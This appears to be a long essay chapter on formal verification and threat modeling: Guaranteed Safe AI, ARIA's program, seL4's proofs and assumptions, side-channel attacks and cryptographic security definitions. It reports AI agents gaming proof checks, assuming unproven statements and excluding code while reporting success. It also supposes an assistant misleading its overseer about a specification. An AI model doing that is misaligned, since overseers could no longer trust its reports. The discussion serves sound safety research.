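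Suppose the hospital's administrator asks for a server that keeps criminals away from patient records. A security specialist who has heard of callers tricking nurses into revealing passwords could restate this as a requirement that the server never send a record to a device that lacks one of forty hardware keys, even if the attacker can send any message and knows every password. The mind-free system receives only this requirement. The assumption that the attacker knows every password gives the system all it needs from the specialist's knowledge of nurses, without revealing how to manipulate them.

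The argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* depends on this kind of translation, but Kumar and Garrabrant did not show how to do it. They noted that even if a system mastered theorem proving, it would still be unclear how to turn theorems into something people value.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed version of this division of labor. It generalizes a proposal for provably safe systems by Tegmark and Omohundro, who are also among its authors. The paper aims to provide a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's behavior and allows any method of training the AI, but it separates stating a problem from solving it, as the third view requires.

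The approach has three components. The hospital examples in the table are illustrative.

| Component | What it does | Who would write it | For the hospital's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's output affects the world | Engineers, for equipment they understand well; AI with expert audits, for more complex systems | What the server's hardware does with each message, and what an attacker can send |
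| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | People, for limited properties; AI from parts that people audit, for broader ones | No record goes to a device without a key |
| Verifier | Checks that the output meets the specification, given the world model | People write a small proof checker; AI finds the proofs | Accepts or rejects a proposed server program |

The threat model is part of the world model. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same job as the original and to have none of the listed kinds of vulnerability. The world model includes a model of the attacker's capabilities.

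Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how to train an AI that finds proofs. It would interact only with a theorem prover and read only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world. That is close to a mind-free system, but the plan doesn't fully exclude knowledge of people. Some computer science papers are about what people do, such as Anderson's survey of cash machine fraud. The plan also uses capable language models to turn the informal literature into formal statements, and the language models available for that job were trained on text that contains a lot about people.

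### People as a list of things they might do

A world model for the hospital has to include the nurses somehow. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and readable, and they point out that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest *nondeterminism* instead. The modeler lists a set *H* of ways people might behave, without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier checks the design against all of them. The earlier condition for a worst-case defense becomes

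L(d, a, h) = 0 for every *a* in *A* and every *h* in *H*.

If *H* includes a nurse reading her password to a caller, the verifier rejects a login page that requires only a password, even if nobody has explained why she would do that.

The difficulty is deciding what to include in *H*. A nurse could also photograph a record and post it online. If *H* includes that, no server that shows records to nurses can pass. The modeler therefore has to leave out some things that nurses could do but probably won't, which requires a judgment about nurses. On the third view, a human makes that judgment and gives the system only the resulting list. But if the human leaves out too much, the proof will succeed and the attack will still work.

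Critics have raised this point about a harder threat, an AI that exploits human psychology. A commenter on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) asked how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology". Such an overapproximation would be a set large enough to contain everything people might do but small enough to allow a useful proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a verified property will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. They recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup when observations contradict the model. ε is hard to estimate from experience when the attacker is adaptive, because an attacker who finds a mistake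 in the model can exploit it at every step.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple led at first. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop machine learning for the program, but it cancelled the plan and moved the £18 million set aside for it into mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

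It then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to evaluate them as adversaries would. In 2025, Dalrymple's favored demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

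Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) sets out the program's current plan, which runs to the end of 2027. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The program is therefore also funding tools that help people state what they want and show them hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

This keeps the division of labor but gives up on keeping the system ignorant of people, since the general models that will do the engineering learned from human writing. A proof checker limits the harm such a model can do in the code, but not in the specification. An AI assistant that helps the hospital's administrator say what she wants has to model her to some extent, and Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep systems that model people out of this step. If the assistant misleads her, she may approve a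 bad specification, and every later proof will still be valid. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help the program still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

### How training brings people in

A system can also learn about people from the way they train it. In a 2021 conversation, Garrabrant and Shah argued about how much this matters. Shah suggested rating human modeling on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of treating it as something a system either does or doesn't do. He thought a system's position on the scale depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether humans provide the feedback. On this view, a physics system can stay low on the scale even if people train it, but a marketing system can't.

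Garrabrant objected that overseeing a system gives it information about the overseers. He and Shah largely came to agree that how much it learns depends on the kind of feedback. Engineers who tell a system only whether its bridge design holds the load reveal little about themselves. If they also grade its reasoning, they reveal how they think and what they find convincing. Shah said he hadn't appreciated this at the start. He guessed, using numbers he admitted making up, that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold, but in a marketing system by only about 1%.

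Verified software does well by this standard. A proof checker gives feedback only on results, without human involvement. Dalrymple told ARIA that this feedback is also much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a program has to be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones.

Without feedback on its reasoning, however, a system has to find its own ways of thinking through something like evolution, and people may not be able to follow them. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that this risk is different in kind from the risk of manipulation. Garrabrant thought that twenty years of work might make it possible to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope of telling whether a system models people honestly or to manipulate them, so he wanted researchers to explore forbidding systems from thinking about people at all. But Shah expected oversight to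 work well enough and thought it far more likely to succeed than a ban.

Shah also thought a system's ignorance of humans would protect people less as systems improved. A system somewhat smarter than humans might be safer for knowing little about them, but a far smarter one with goals of its own could learn about them quickly. But he favored steering AI toward engineering and away from jobs like sales, so the two men disagree less about a system that designs pump controllers than about general AI.

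### The difficulty of writing the specification

Opponents of the third view argue that it leaves people with the hardest part of the work. Dickson (2024) makes the most detailed case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers on the Perseverance Mars mission used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the lander would not fail because of bugs in its own software. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. One analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

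Dickson thinks the AI threats that matter most are even harder to specify, because they involve human bodies and minds. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a person over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. For misinformation, the modeler wouldn't know whose mind to simulate, since the reader of a chatbot's answer could send it to anyone.

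Some commenters on Dickson's post argue that he attacks a stronger claim than his opponents make. Agustín Martinez Suñe pointed out that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require a zero failure rate, since a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Another commenter noted that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed proving narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log into a machine without the correct credentials.

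The login property did not stop the caller who persuaded a nurse to reveal her password. Proving only a narrow property answers Dickson's claim that proofs are infeasible, but somebody still has to notice that the narrow property isn't enough.

His objection is weaker against software defense than against the threats he emphasizes, because a program is a system of symbols. Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he broadly favors using AI to build verified software. But he said this could not replace other work on AI safety, and he thought it was uncompetitive as an alternative to generally capable AI.

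This view gives people the job of modeling threats, which they aren't especially good at. In the study Mead described, no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. A mind-free system could help by listing every assumption its proof depends on, so that people could consider whether an attacker might break each one. For example, it could list the assumption that no outsider has a hardware key, but a person would have to think of the new employee who lends her key to a friendly attacker posing as a technician.

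### Whether ignorance can be produced

The third view also assumes that developers can build a system that is good at engineering but knows almost nothing about people. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

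Developers can therefore make a small model durably ignorant of one technical subject, but knowledge of how people think is harder to filter out. Even a mathematical proof shows what its author expected readers to find obvious, so removing every document that reveals how its author thinks would leave very little text. Testing whether the filtering worked would also be harder. Biologists can write exam questions about viruses, but a system could fail a psychology exam and still have learned from thousands of code reviews which mistakes reviewers miss.

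Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. A mind-free system would receive the threat model there, along with whatever logs and code the job requires. Even if it started out ignorant of people, it could learn about them from this material while it works, so someone would have to edit all of it.

Developers could avoid human text altogether. Garrabrant pointed to programs that become excellent at Go without modeling humans, and hoped something similar might work for physics in a simulated world. Shah accepted that this can work for particular problems, such as protein folding, but would bet against it for scientific reasoning in general, because it is so much easier to learn how to reason by learning from people.

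A simulated world might still teach a system about opponents. Garrabrant and Shah both thought a plan like this should probably exclude reasoning about agents in general, because a system could use such reasoning against whoever is running it, even without knowing that they are human. This is difficult in defense, because an adaptive attacker is an agent. A system that proves a pump safe against every possible command doesn't have to reason about who sends the commands. But if it can't find such a proof, it may have to guess which command a clever opponent would try next.

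## Whether a proof of security covers the attacks that happen

Some of the most thorough proofs about real software concern seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use the processor, memory and attached devices. The hospital could keep its patient records and its public web server on one computer and rely on seL4 to separate them. Whether that would stop real attackers depends on what the theorems state and assume.

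### From a specification to machine code

The proof starts from an abstract specification, which defines what the kernel does but not how. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) gives scheduling as an example. The abstract specification requires only that the kernel pick some program that is ready to run. In a more detailed description, which a tool derives from a Haskell prototype, the kernel picks the first ready program with the highest priority. Below that is the C code, with the data structures and shortcuts that make the kernel fast.

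Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then confirms that each description *refines* the one above it. This means that the lower one can do only what the higher one allows. For any starting state and any sequence of events,

behaviors of the C code ⊆ behaviors of the abstract specification.

The C code has been proved to follow the specification, so if the specification never lets the kernel crash, the code can't crash either. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) reports that this proof took about 25 person-years and that the kernel has 8,830 lines of C. A compiler could still make mistakes when it translates the C into machine code, but on some processors another tool checks the translation, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

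The developers also proved two security theorems, *integrity* (a program cannot change data without permission) and *confidentiality* (a program cannot learn data without permission). They proved both for the abstract specification, which is far simpler than the C code, and refinement extends the results to the code.

Refinement doesn't always preserve confidentiality, however. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run either of two ready programs. A kernel could run program A when a secret bit is 1 and program B otherwise. It would satisfy the specification but reveal the bit to anyone who noticed which program ran. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every free choice whose outcome a program could see, which took about 23 of the 51 person-months they spent on confidentiality. They also had the kernel switch between groups of programs on a fixed schedule.

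### What the observer can see

The confidentiality theorem is a form of *noninterference*, the property that an observer can't distinguish two runs of a system that differ only in their secrets. Suppose an attacker controls the hospital's web server, and a patient's record contains a diagnosis of diabetes in one run but not in the other. If the attacker sees exactly the same things through the server in both runs, they can't use it to learn the diagnosis.

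Write s ≈ t when the states s and t look the same to the observer. In the simplest case, where nobody may send the observer anything, the theorem states that

if s ≈ t, then sₙ ≈ tₙ for every number of steps n,

where sₙ and tₙ are the states that s and t reach after n steps. seL4's version also handles permitted communication. The two starting states must then agree on the contents of every partition, or isolated group of programs, that may send the observer information.

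Which leaks the proof rules out depends on the meaning of ≈. For Murray and colleagues, two states look the same to an observer if they agree on the processor registers, the memory the observer may read, and the kernel's data about the observer's own programs. The observer can also count timer ticks but has no finer clock. This list is a threat model, because the definition excludes leaks through anything else.

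In the rest of their threat model, all software outside the kernel is malicious once the system has started, and the malicious programs cooperate. The attacker knows all the code and can run any instructions, but the hardware is trustworthy and nobody can physically access the machine. This is a capability model because none of it describes what the attacker wants or believes.

Murray and colleagues write that trying to prove the theorem also revealed leaks, some of which surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last program gives up its reference to it, so a program that gave up its own reference could find out whether another program still held one. They closed this leak by keeping a spare reference that no program can delete. Attempting the proof thus exposed the kind of flaw that Schneier relies on the security mindset to find,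 although it could only expose leaks through things already in the model.

### What the proofs assume

The developers publish their remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The table gives the main ones, with illustrative failures.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A memory cell changes although no program wrote to it |
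| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | The kernel hands one program's data to another |
| The boot code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | A program starts with permissions it shouldn't have |
| No device writes directly to memory, unless engineers have verified its driver | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak | A program infers a secret from how long something takes |

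Only the confidentiality theorem needs the last assumption, which the developers say is false. Their proof covers leaks through the kernel's stored data but not through timing.

Publishing such a list helps defenders because they can concentrate on a few points instead of reading thousands of lines of code, but many people overlook it. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Even experts need time to understand what the developers proved. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported needing about a week of work to understand the main correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

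### A secret that leaks through time

A short program shows how much it can matter when a specification leaves out timing. Suppose a device in the hospital accepts commands from anyone who sends a secret of 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values. The specification requires the device to accept the right secret and reject everything else. The device's program compares the guess with the secret one byte at a time and rejects the guess at the first mismatch, so it meets the specification.

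An attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" may need up to 256¹⁶ guesses, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 10²² years. But an attacker who can also measure response times precisely can try all 256 values for the first byte and notice that one takes slightly longer to reject, because the program went on to check the second byte. The attacker keeps that value and repeats the process for the next byte. Finding the whole secret takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. If the measurements are so noisy that the attacker has to repeat each guess a thousand times, the total is about four million.

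Noninterference detects the flaw once the list of observable outputs includes response time. If a wrong guess begins with K, the device gives the same answer whether the secret begins with K or Q, but it takes longer when the secret begins with K. An engineer can fix this by making the program compare all sixteen bytes before it answers.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified. Philipp notes that no functional proof can detect a leak through timing. He checked some of the cryptographic code for such leaks with two testing tools, which can find a leak but can't prove that there is none.

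### Rowhammer and Spectre

Some leaks come from the processor or the memory, so fixing the program isn't always enough. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so frequently that bits flip in neighboring rows, which the program may have no permission to change. In earlier formal models, a memory cell changed only when something wrote to it.

*Spectre*, which became public in January 2018, exploits processors that predict what a program will do next. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a program that reads item i of a list only if i is smaller than the list's length. While the processor is still checking i, it may read the item. If the check fails, it discards the result, but the read has already changed the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker can detect the change by timing later reads. In a model without such prediction,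 an engineer could have given a valid proof that this program never touches any part of the cache outside the list and its own variables, even though that claim would have been false on many modern processors.

Each of these attacks violates an assumption on the developers' list, so none of them refutes seL4's theorems. Rowhammer breaks the assumption about hardware, and Spectre depends on timing. Murray and colleagues wrote in 2013 that timing leaks through shared caches "certainly exist" in seL4, so they knowingly left them out. The hospital would still have lost its records, but anyone who had read the assumptions would have known where the system might be vulnerable.

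### Bringing time into the proof

A group at UNSW Sydney is trying to extend seL4's proofs to timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes their approach, called *time protection*. Suppose the web server and the records program take turns on one processor. When the records program uses part of the cache, it pushes out some of the web server's data. The web server's next read of that data is slow, which reveals which part of memory the records program used.

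Under time protection, the kernel either splits such hardware between the programs or resets it before the next program's turn. A reset can take longer when there is more to clear, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time before running the next program. This prevents a whole class of leaks without anyone having to predict which one an attacker would use.

Researchers who tested the idea on common x86 and ARM processors found that these lacked instructions to reset many of the relevant parts, so some leaks could not be closed. Sison reports that an experimental processor developed with ETH Zürich now has the missing features. The proof is unfinished. Liang explains that it requires showing that the kernel touches only the right part of memory when a program calls it. His thesis demonstrates a method for this on a small part of the kernel.

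A finished proof would still depend on the hardware implementing the new instructions as specified. It would also cover only the hardware state in the model, so information could still leak through something else, such as the processor's power consumption.

### Whether physics could have predicted these leaks

Someone who knew enough physics could, in principle, have predicted both attacks. Rowhammer results from how memory cells hold electric charge, and Spectre from how engineers designed the processor. Neither depends on what anyone believes or wants. A mind-free system with detailed knowledge of chips might be better than people at finding such effects.

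In practice, a proof can't cover all the physics of a computer, so engineers have to leave most of it out, and which parts they can safely omit depends on whether there is an attacker. A delay of a few nanoseconds is harmless until an attacker measures it. Memory that works for ordinary programs may fail under a pattern of reads that only an attacker would choose. Testing for normal use could therefore miss both problems.

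A system could avoid this mistake by checking two things about every physical effect: whether any sequence of instructions can make it change or reveal a secret, and whether an outsider could measure the result. Both checks consider the worst case, so they don't require a model of anyone's mind. It is harder to know the hardware well enough to carry them out. Sison notes that one software method for hiding cache use is infeasible to verify without an accurate description of how the cache chooses what to keep, and asking a manufacturer for that would be intrusive. Murray and van Oorschot see no guarantee that researchers won't discover another exotic processor feature that their models lack.

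Defenders may again need to know about attackers when they find a leak they can't close. In 2013 Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully eliminate timing leaks on ordinary modern hardware. They advised reducing the amount of information leaked to a degree that suits each system's "risk profile". A hospital that follows this advice has to estimate who might want its records and how hard they would try, which requires a model of attackers' behavior. Time protection on suitable hardware is an attempt to make that estimate unnecessary.

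### Attacks on a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. The program's engineers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team of professional penetration testers tried to break into both. The testers had all the designs, source code and compiled programs (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*), so the engineers could not rely on secrecy.

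Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how testers took control of the original quadcopter through a series of small steps. They used the drone's Wi-Fi to reach the Linux system that ran its camera software. A flaw in memory protection there gave them access to the encryption keys, which they replaced with their own. They then flew the drone from their own ground station. The engineers responded by moving the camera into a separate partition. An attacker could still disrupt the camera but couldn't get from there to the flight controls or the keys.

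The red team also took over the original Little Bird, starting from a USB port. After the engineers rebuilt its software, the red team had six weeks to break in again and failed, according to DARPA. They then received access to the camera's partition but couldn't get out of it. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot Heiser (2021), of the seL4 team, reported that they also failed.

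The trials are good evidence that strict separation can contain skilled people who know the whole design. But it comes from the program's funder and participants, and one team's failure over six weeks doesn't prove that no attack exists. It is also hard to tell how much of the success came from the proofs and how much from moving the camera away from the controls. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs. The engineers considered this acceptable because seL4 stood between that computer and the outside world.

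The engineers had also decided in advance which attacks to exclude. They assumed that an authorized user may give any command, even one that crashes the aircraft. If an attacker takes over that user's identity, Cofer and colleagues write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible." The hospital's login page had the same gap. The engineers also could not rule out radio jamming, so they specified what the aircraft should do when it loses contact.

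The engineers relied on a public catalogue of known attacks and another of common software weaknesses to write the requirements. The requirements therefore drew on past attacks in a technical form, as STRIDE does.

### Bugs at the edges

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the places where verified software goes wrong. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers and make the copies agree. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs:

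- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools approve incorrect programs.
- Two were in the specifications.

They found no bugs in the verified protocols, though they searched for them specifically and mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The faulty connecting parts were typically a few hundred lines of code.

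Some of the bugs could cause trouble by accident. Chapar's servers, for example, applied an update again if the network delivered it twice, which could overwrite newer data. Others would mainly be useful to an attacker. In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of a record. The server would also carry out the second command, and later requests then returned the wrong data. The verified code behaved as proved for the commands it received, but the unverified code had passed it a command that nobody should have been able to send.

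Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalizing from a sample of only three prototypes. But an adaptive attacker who knows which parts have proofs will concentrate on the parts that don't, and defenders can concentrate on them too. A tool that Fonseca and colleagues built to test the edges could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, without any information about who might exploit them.

seL4 has an edge of its own where programs call the kernel. Sison points out that nobody has fully proved that the abstract specification matches the reference manual, which is what people who write programs for seL4 actually read. His group has almost finished the missing proofs for a few of the kernel's functions.

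### Software that AI agents prove correct

Proofs on the scale of seL4's were once too expensive for almost everyone, but AI is quickly changing this. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) presents a language-model system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. People had already chosen and stated those theorems, so the benchmark doesn't test whether AI can decide what to prove. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the verification language F-star, reports that AI agents built a verified version of TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures web connections, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proofs.

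Philipp had agents write a collection of security software in which the verification tool proved 49,280 separate statements. He estimates, based on only one comparison, that the work took 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. For most of the collection, including all the network protocols, the agents proved only that the program would not fail while running, for example by reading outside its memory, and not that it computed the right thing.

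In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, both sides compute a shared key by scrambling several values in a fixed order. An agent swapped two of the values. Every proof still passed because none covered the order, and the two sides appeared to connect. The error was discovered when OpenSSH, an independent program, could not exchange the first encrypted message. If the same agent had written both ends with the same mistake, they might have worked together, so testing against independent software was an important check.

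A wrong specification sometimes makes a proof fail, which gives people a chance to notice the error. *KVerus* (2026) presents a tool that writes proofs for Rust programs, and describes a case in which repeated proof failures led a human expert to two missing conditions. The swapped SSH values caused no such failure.

Programs with stronger proofs have also failed outside the code the proofs covered. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) concerns lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in the proof language Lean. The blogger removed the proofs so that an AI agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had the agent attack the program over a weekend. The agent ran it on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

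One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. A 156-byte file can be labeled as containing 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, which brings the total to 2⁶⁴ + 23. That is too large for a 64-bit number, so it wraps around to 23. The runtime then sets aside 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. This is the same kind of flaw as in the hospital's unrepaired server.

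The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads a file's header, which the agents had not verified. This code accepted the size stated in the file without checking it, so the program ran out of memory and crashed. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing what the program has compressed returns the original data. An attacker can send a file that the program didn't compress, so this theorem gives little protection against malicious files.

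An AI agent writing proofs may also bypass the checks on its own work. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some statements told the tool to assume them and reported success. After he forbade this, the agent excluded many pieces of code from checking. Human review caught the false assumptions. Philipp kept relying on human review because excluding code is sometimes legitimate, which makes an automatic ban impractical.

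The checking tools can also be wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found errors in three proof checkers and in five solvers, programs that search for a way to violate a property and report when none exists. One of the solvers was Z3, which seL4's developers use in checking the machine code. If a solver wrongly reports that no attack exists, nobody can detect the error from the answer alone. Philipp therefore required each solver to write out its reasoning, and accepted the answer only if a small, verified checker approved every step. When he planted attacks to test the process, these checkers stopped all of them, but the tools meant to keep the agents from cheating failed in six places until he fixed them.

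Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep an agent from knowing about its auditors, but it doesn't need that knowledge to silence a failed proof or exploit a bug in a solver. It needs only a reward for passing the check and technical knowledge of the tools, which a mind-free system would have plenty of.

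## Whether limits on computing power can stand in for an attacker's mind

Cryptographers have gone further than most defenders in describing an attacker without referring to psychology. Their attacker is any procedure that finishes within a certain number of steps, regardless of its purpose or how clever its designer was. They call a system secure if no such procedure could win a simple game.

### A game with two messages

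Suppose the hospital sends test results to a clinic, each of them either "positive" or "negative". It encrypts them with a secret key of *n* random bits. In the *indistinguishability game*, an attacker plays against a referee who uses the same cipher:

1. The referee picks a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length.
3. The referee flips a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
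4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure how much better the attacker does:

advantage = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|.

An attacker who guesses correctly 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. The attacker chooses both messages, and someone who can't tell which one was encrypted can't read an encrypted diagnosis either. The hospital therefore doesn't need to know what a thief already knows about a patient or hopes to find out.

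The cipher in which a general flips a coin gives every attacker an advantage of exactly zero, but it requires as much key as message. Practical ciphers use a short key many times, and an attacker can always try keys one by one. With a 128-bit key, an attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ keys finds the right one with probability

2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸,

or about one in 280 trillion. At a trillion keys a second, the search would take about 38,000 years.

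The general definition requires that every polynomial-time attacker have a negligible advantage. An attacker is *polynomial-time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length *n*, such as n³. An advantage is *negligible* if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of *n*. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

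The word "every" covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, so the claim doesn't need a model of the attacker's mind. It also makes the claim very hard to prove. For most practical public-key systems, cryptographers instead prove a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. For AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, they rely mainly on decades of failed attempts to break it.

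### An attacker who controls the network

Good encryption isn't enough to make a conversation safe. Suppose a pharmacist's terminal sends an encrypted command to unlock a medicine cabinet. A thief who can't read the command can still record it and send it again at night.

In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published a model that covers such tricks. Their attacker controls the whole network, can read, block, alter, replay or invent any message, and can take part as an ordinary user. The only limit is that the attacker can't decrypt or forge anything without the right key. An engineer who designs against this attacker would have the cabinet send a fresh random number each time and accept only a command that includes it.

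The Dolev-Yao attacker has no habits or preferences, so a program can search through the possible moves. In 1996 Gavin Lowe used such a program to find an attack on an authentication protocol from 1978, in which a dishonest user impersonates one person to another by passing on the first person's messages. But the model treats encryption as flawless, so it leaves out attacks on the encryption itself.

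### How real attacks changed the rules

In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages meant Midway. They had the base there report, without encryption, that it was short of fresh water. The Japanese soon sent an encrypted message saying that AF was short of water. The trick depended on predicting how the Japanese would react, but a cipher designer can assume that attackers can have any message they choose encrypted.

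Cryptographers call this a *chosen-plaintext* attack, and they add it to the game by letting the attacker request as many encryptions as the time limit allows. If a cipher always encrypts "positive" the same way, the attacker can win immediately by requesting the encryption of "positive" and comparing it with the ciphertext they are trying to identify. Designers therefore mix a fresh random value into each encryption.

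A harder version of the game also lets the attacker have messages decrypted. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed in 1998 why this matters, with an attack on a common way of using RSA, a public-key system. The paper's examples included SSL 3.0, which then protected web connections.

The sender padded a message so that the result, *m*, began with two fixed bytes, then encrypted it with RSA as c = mᵉ mod N, where *e* and *N* are public. An attacker who had recorded *c* could pick a number *s* and send the server c × sᵉ mod N, which decrypts to m × s mod N. The server usually returned a padding error. If it didn't, the attacker knew that m × s mod N began with the two fixed bytes, which is true of very few numbers. Each success ruled out most of the remaining candidates for *m*, until only one was left.

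The attack required a few hundred thousand messages, according to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, and led to a new version of the standard. The server revealed only whether each message's padding was valid, which gave the attacker one bit at a time and no decrypted text.

Theorists had described a stronger attacker years earlier. Moni Naor and Moti Yung defined a form of security against chosen ciphertexts in 1990, and Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon strengthened it in 1991. In the stronger version, the attacker may have any ciphertext decrypted except the one from the game. This definition covers Bleichenbacher's attack, because a server that only reports on padding reveals less than one that decrypts, as AQtive Guard's *Chosen ciphertext attacks* points out.

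Theorists considered active attackers first, but most engineers didn't act on their work. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* says that people generally viewed models with such attackers "as theoretical issues". It probably seemed implausible that a server would decrypt messages for a thief. A system that couldn't judge plausibility might have done better by simply assuming that the attacker can make every request except the one that gives away the answer.

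That rule covers only the requests and replies that designers include in the game. The new RSA standard was meant to resist chosen ciphertexts, but a server could still leak information by reporting a failed decryption differently from a failed integrity check. Paul Kocher had shown in 1996 that attackers could find secret keys by timing computations, much like the earlier example of the device that checks a secret byte by byte. Theorists had no general model of such leaks at the time.

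Cryptographers developed *leakage models* in the following decade. In one common kind, the attacker may choose any function of the secret key and learn its result, up to a total of λ bits. This is a worst-case assumption about which bits leak, so the designer doesn't have to predict the attacker's measurements. But λ has to be smaller than the key, or the attacker could ask for all of it. Whether a real chip stays under the limit depends on its electronics, and a detailed recording of its power use can contain far more data than any key. The theory, which came after the practice, therefore still depends on someone measuring the hardware.

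### The dispute over provable security

In 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began a long argument with their paper *Another look at "provable security"*. They held that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently produces misleading papers. Their later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, groups side channels and SSL padding under "inadequate definitions".

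They also object to loose reductions. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who breaks a cipher in *T* steps can solve a hard problem in 2⁴⁰ × *T* steps. If the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the cipher takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps. The cipher may be much stronger, but the proof doesn't show it, and a reader who sees only the word "proof" could easily miss the difference.

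In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding decades of research. He found it "ridiculous to answer such a claim" but did so anyway. He had a stake in the dispute, having written dozens of articles and a two-volume book of the kind they criticized.

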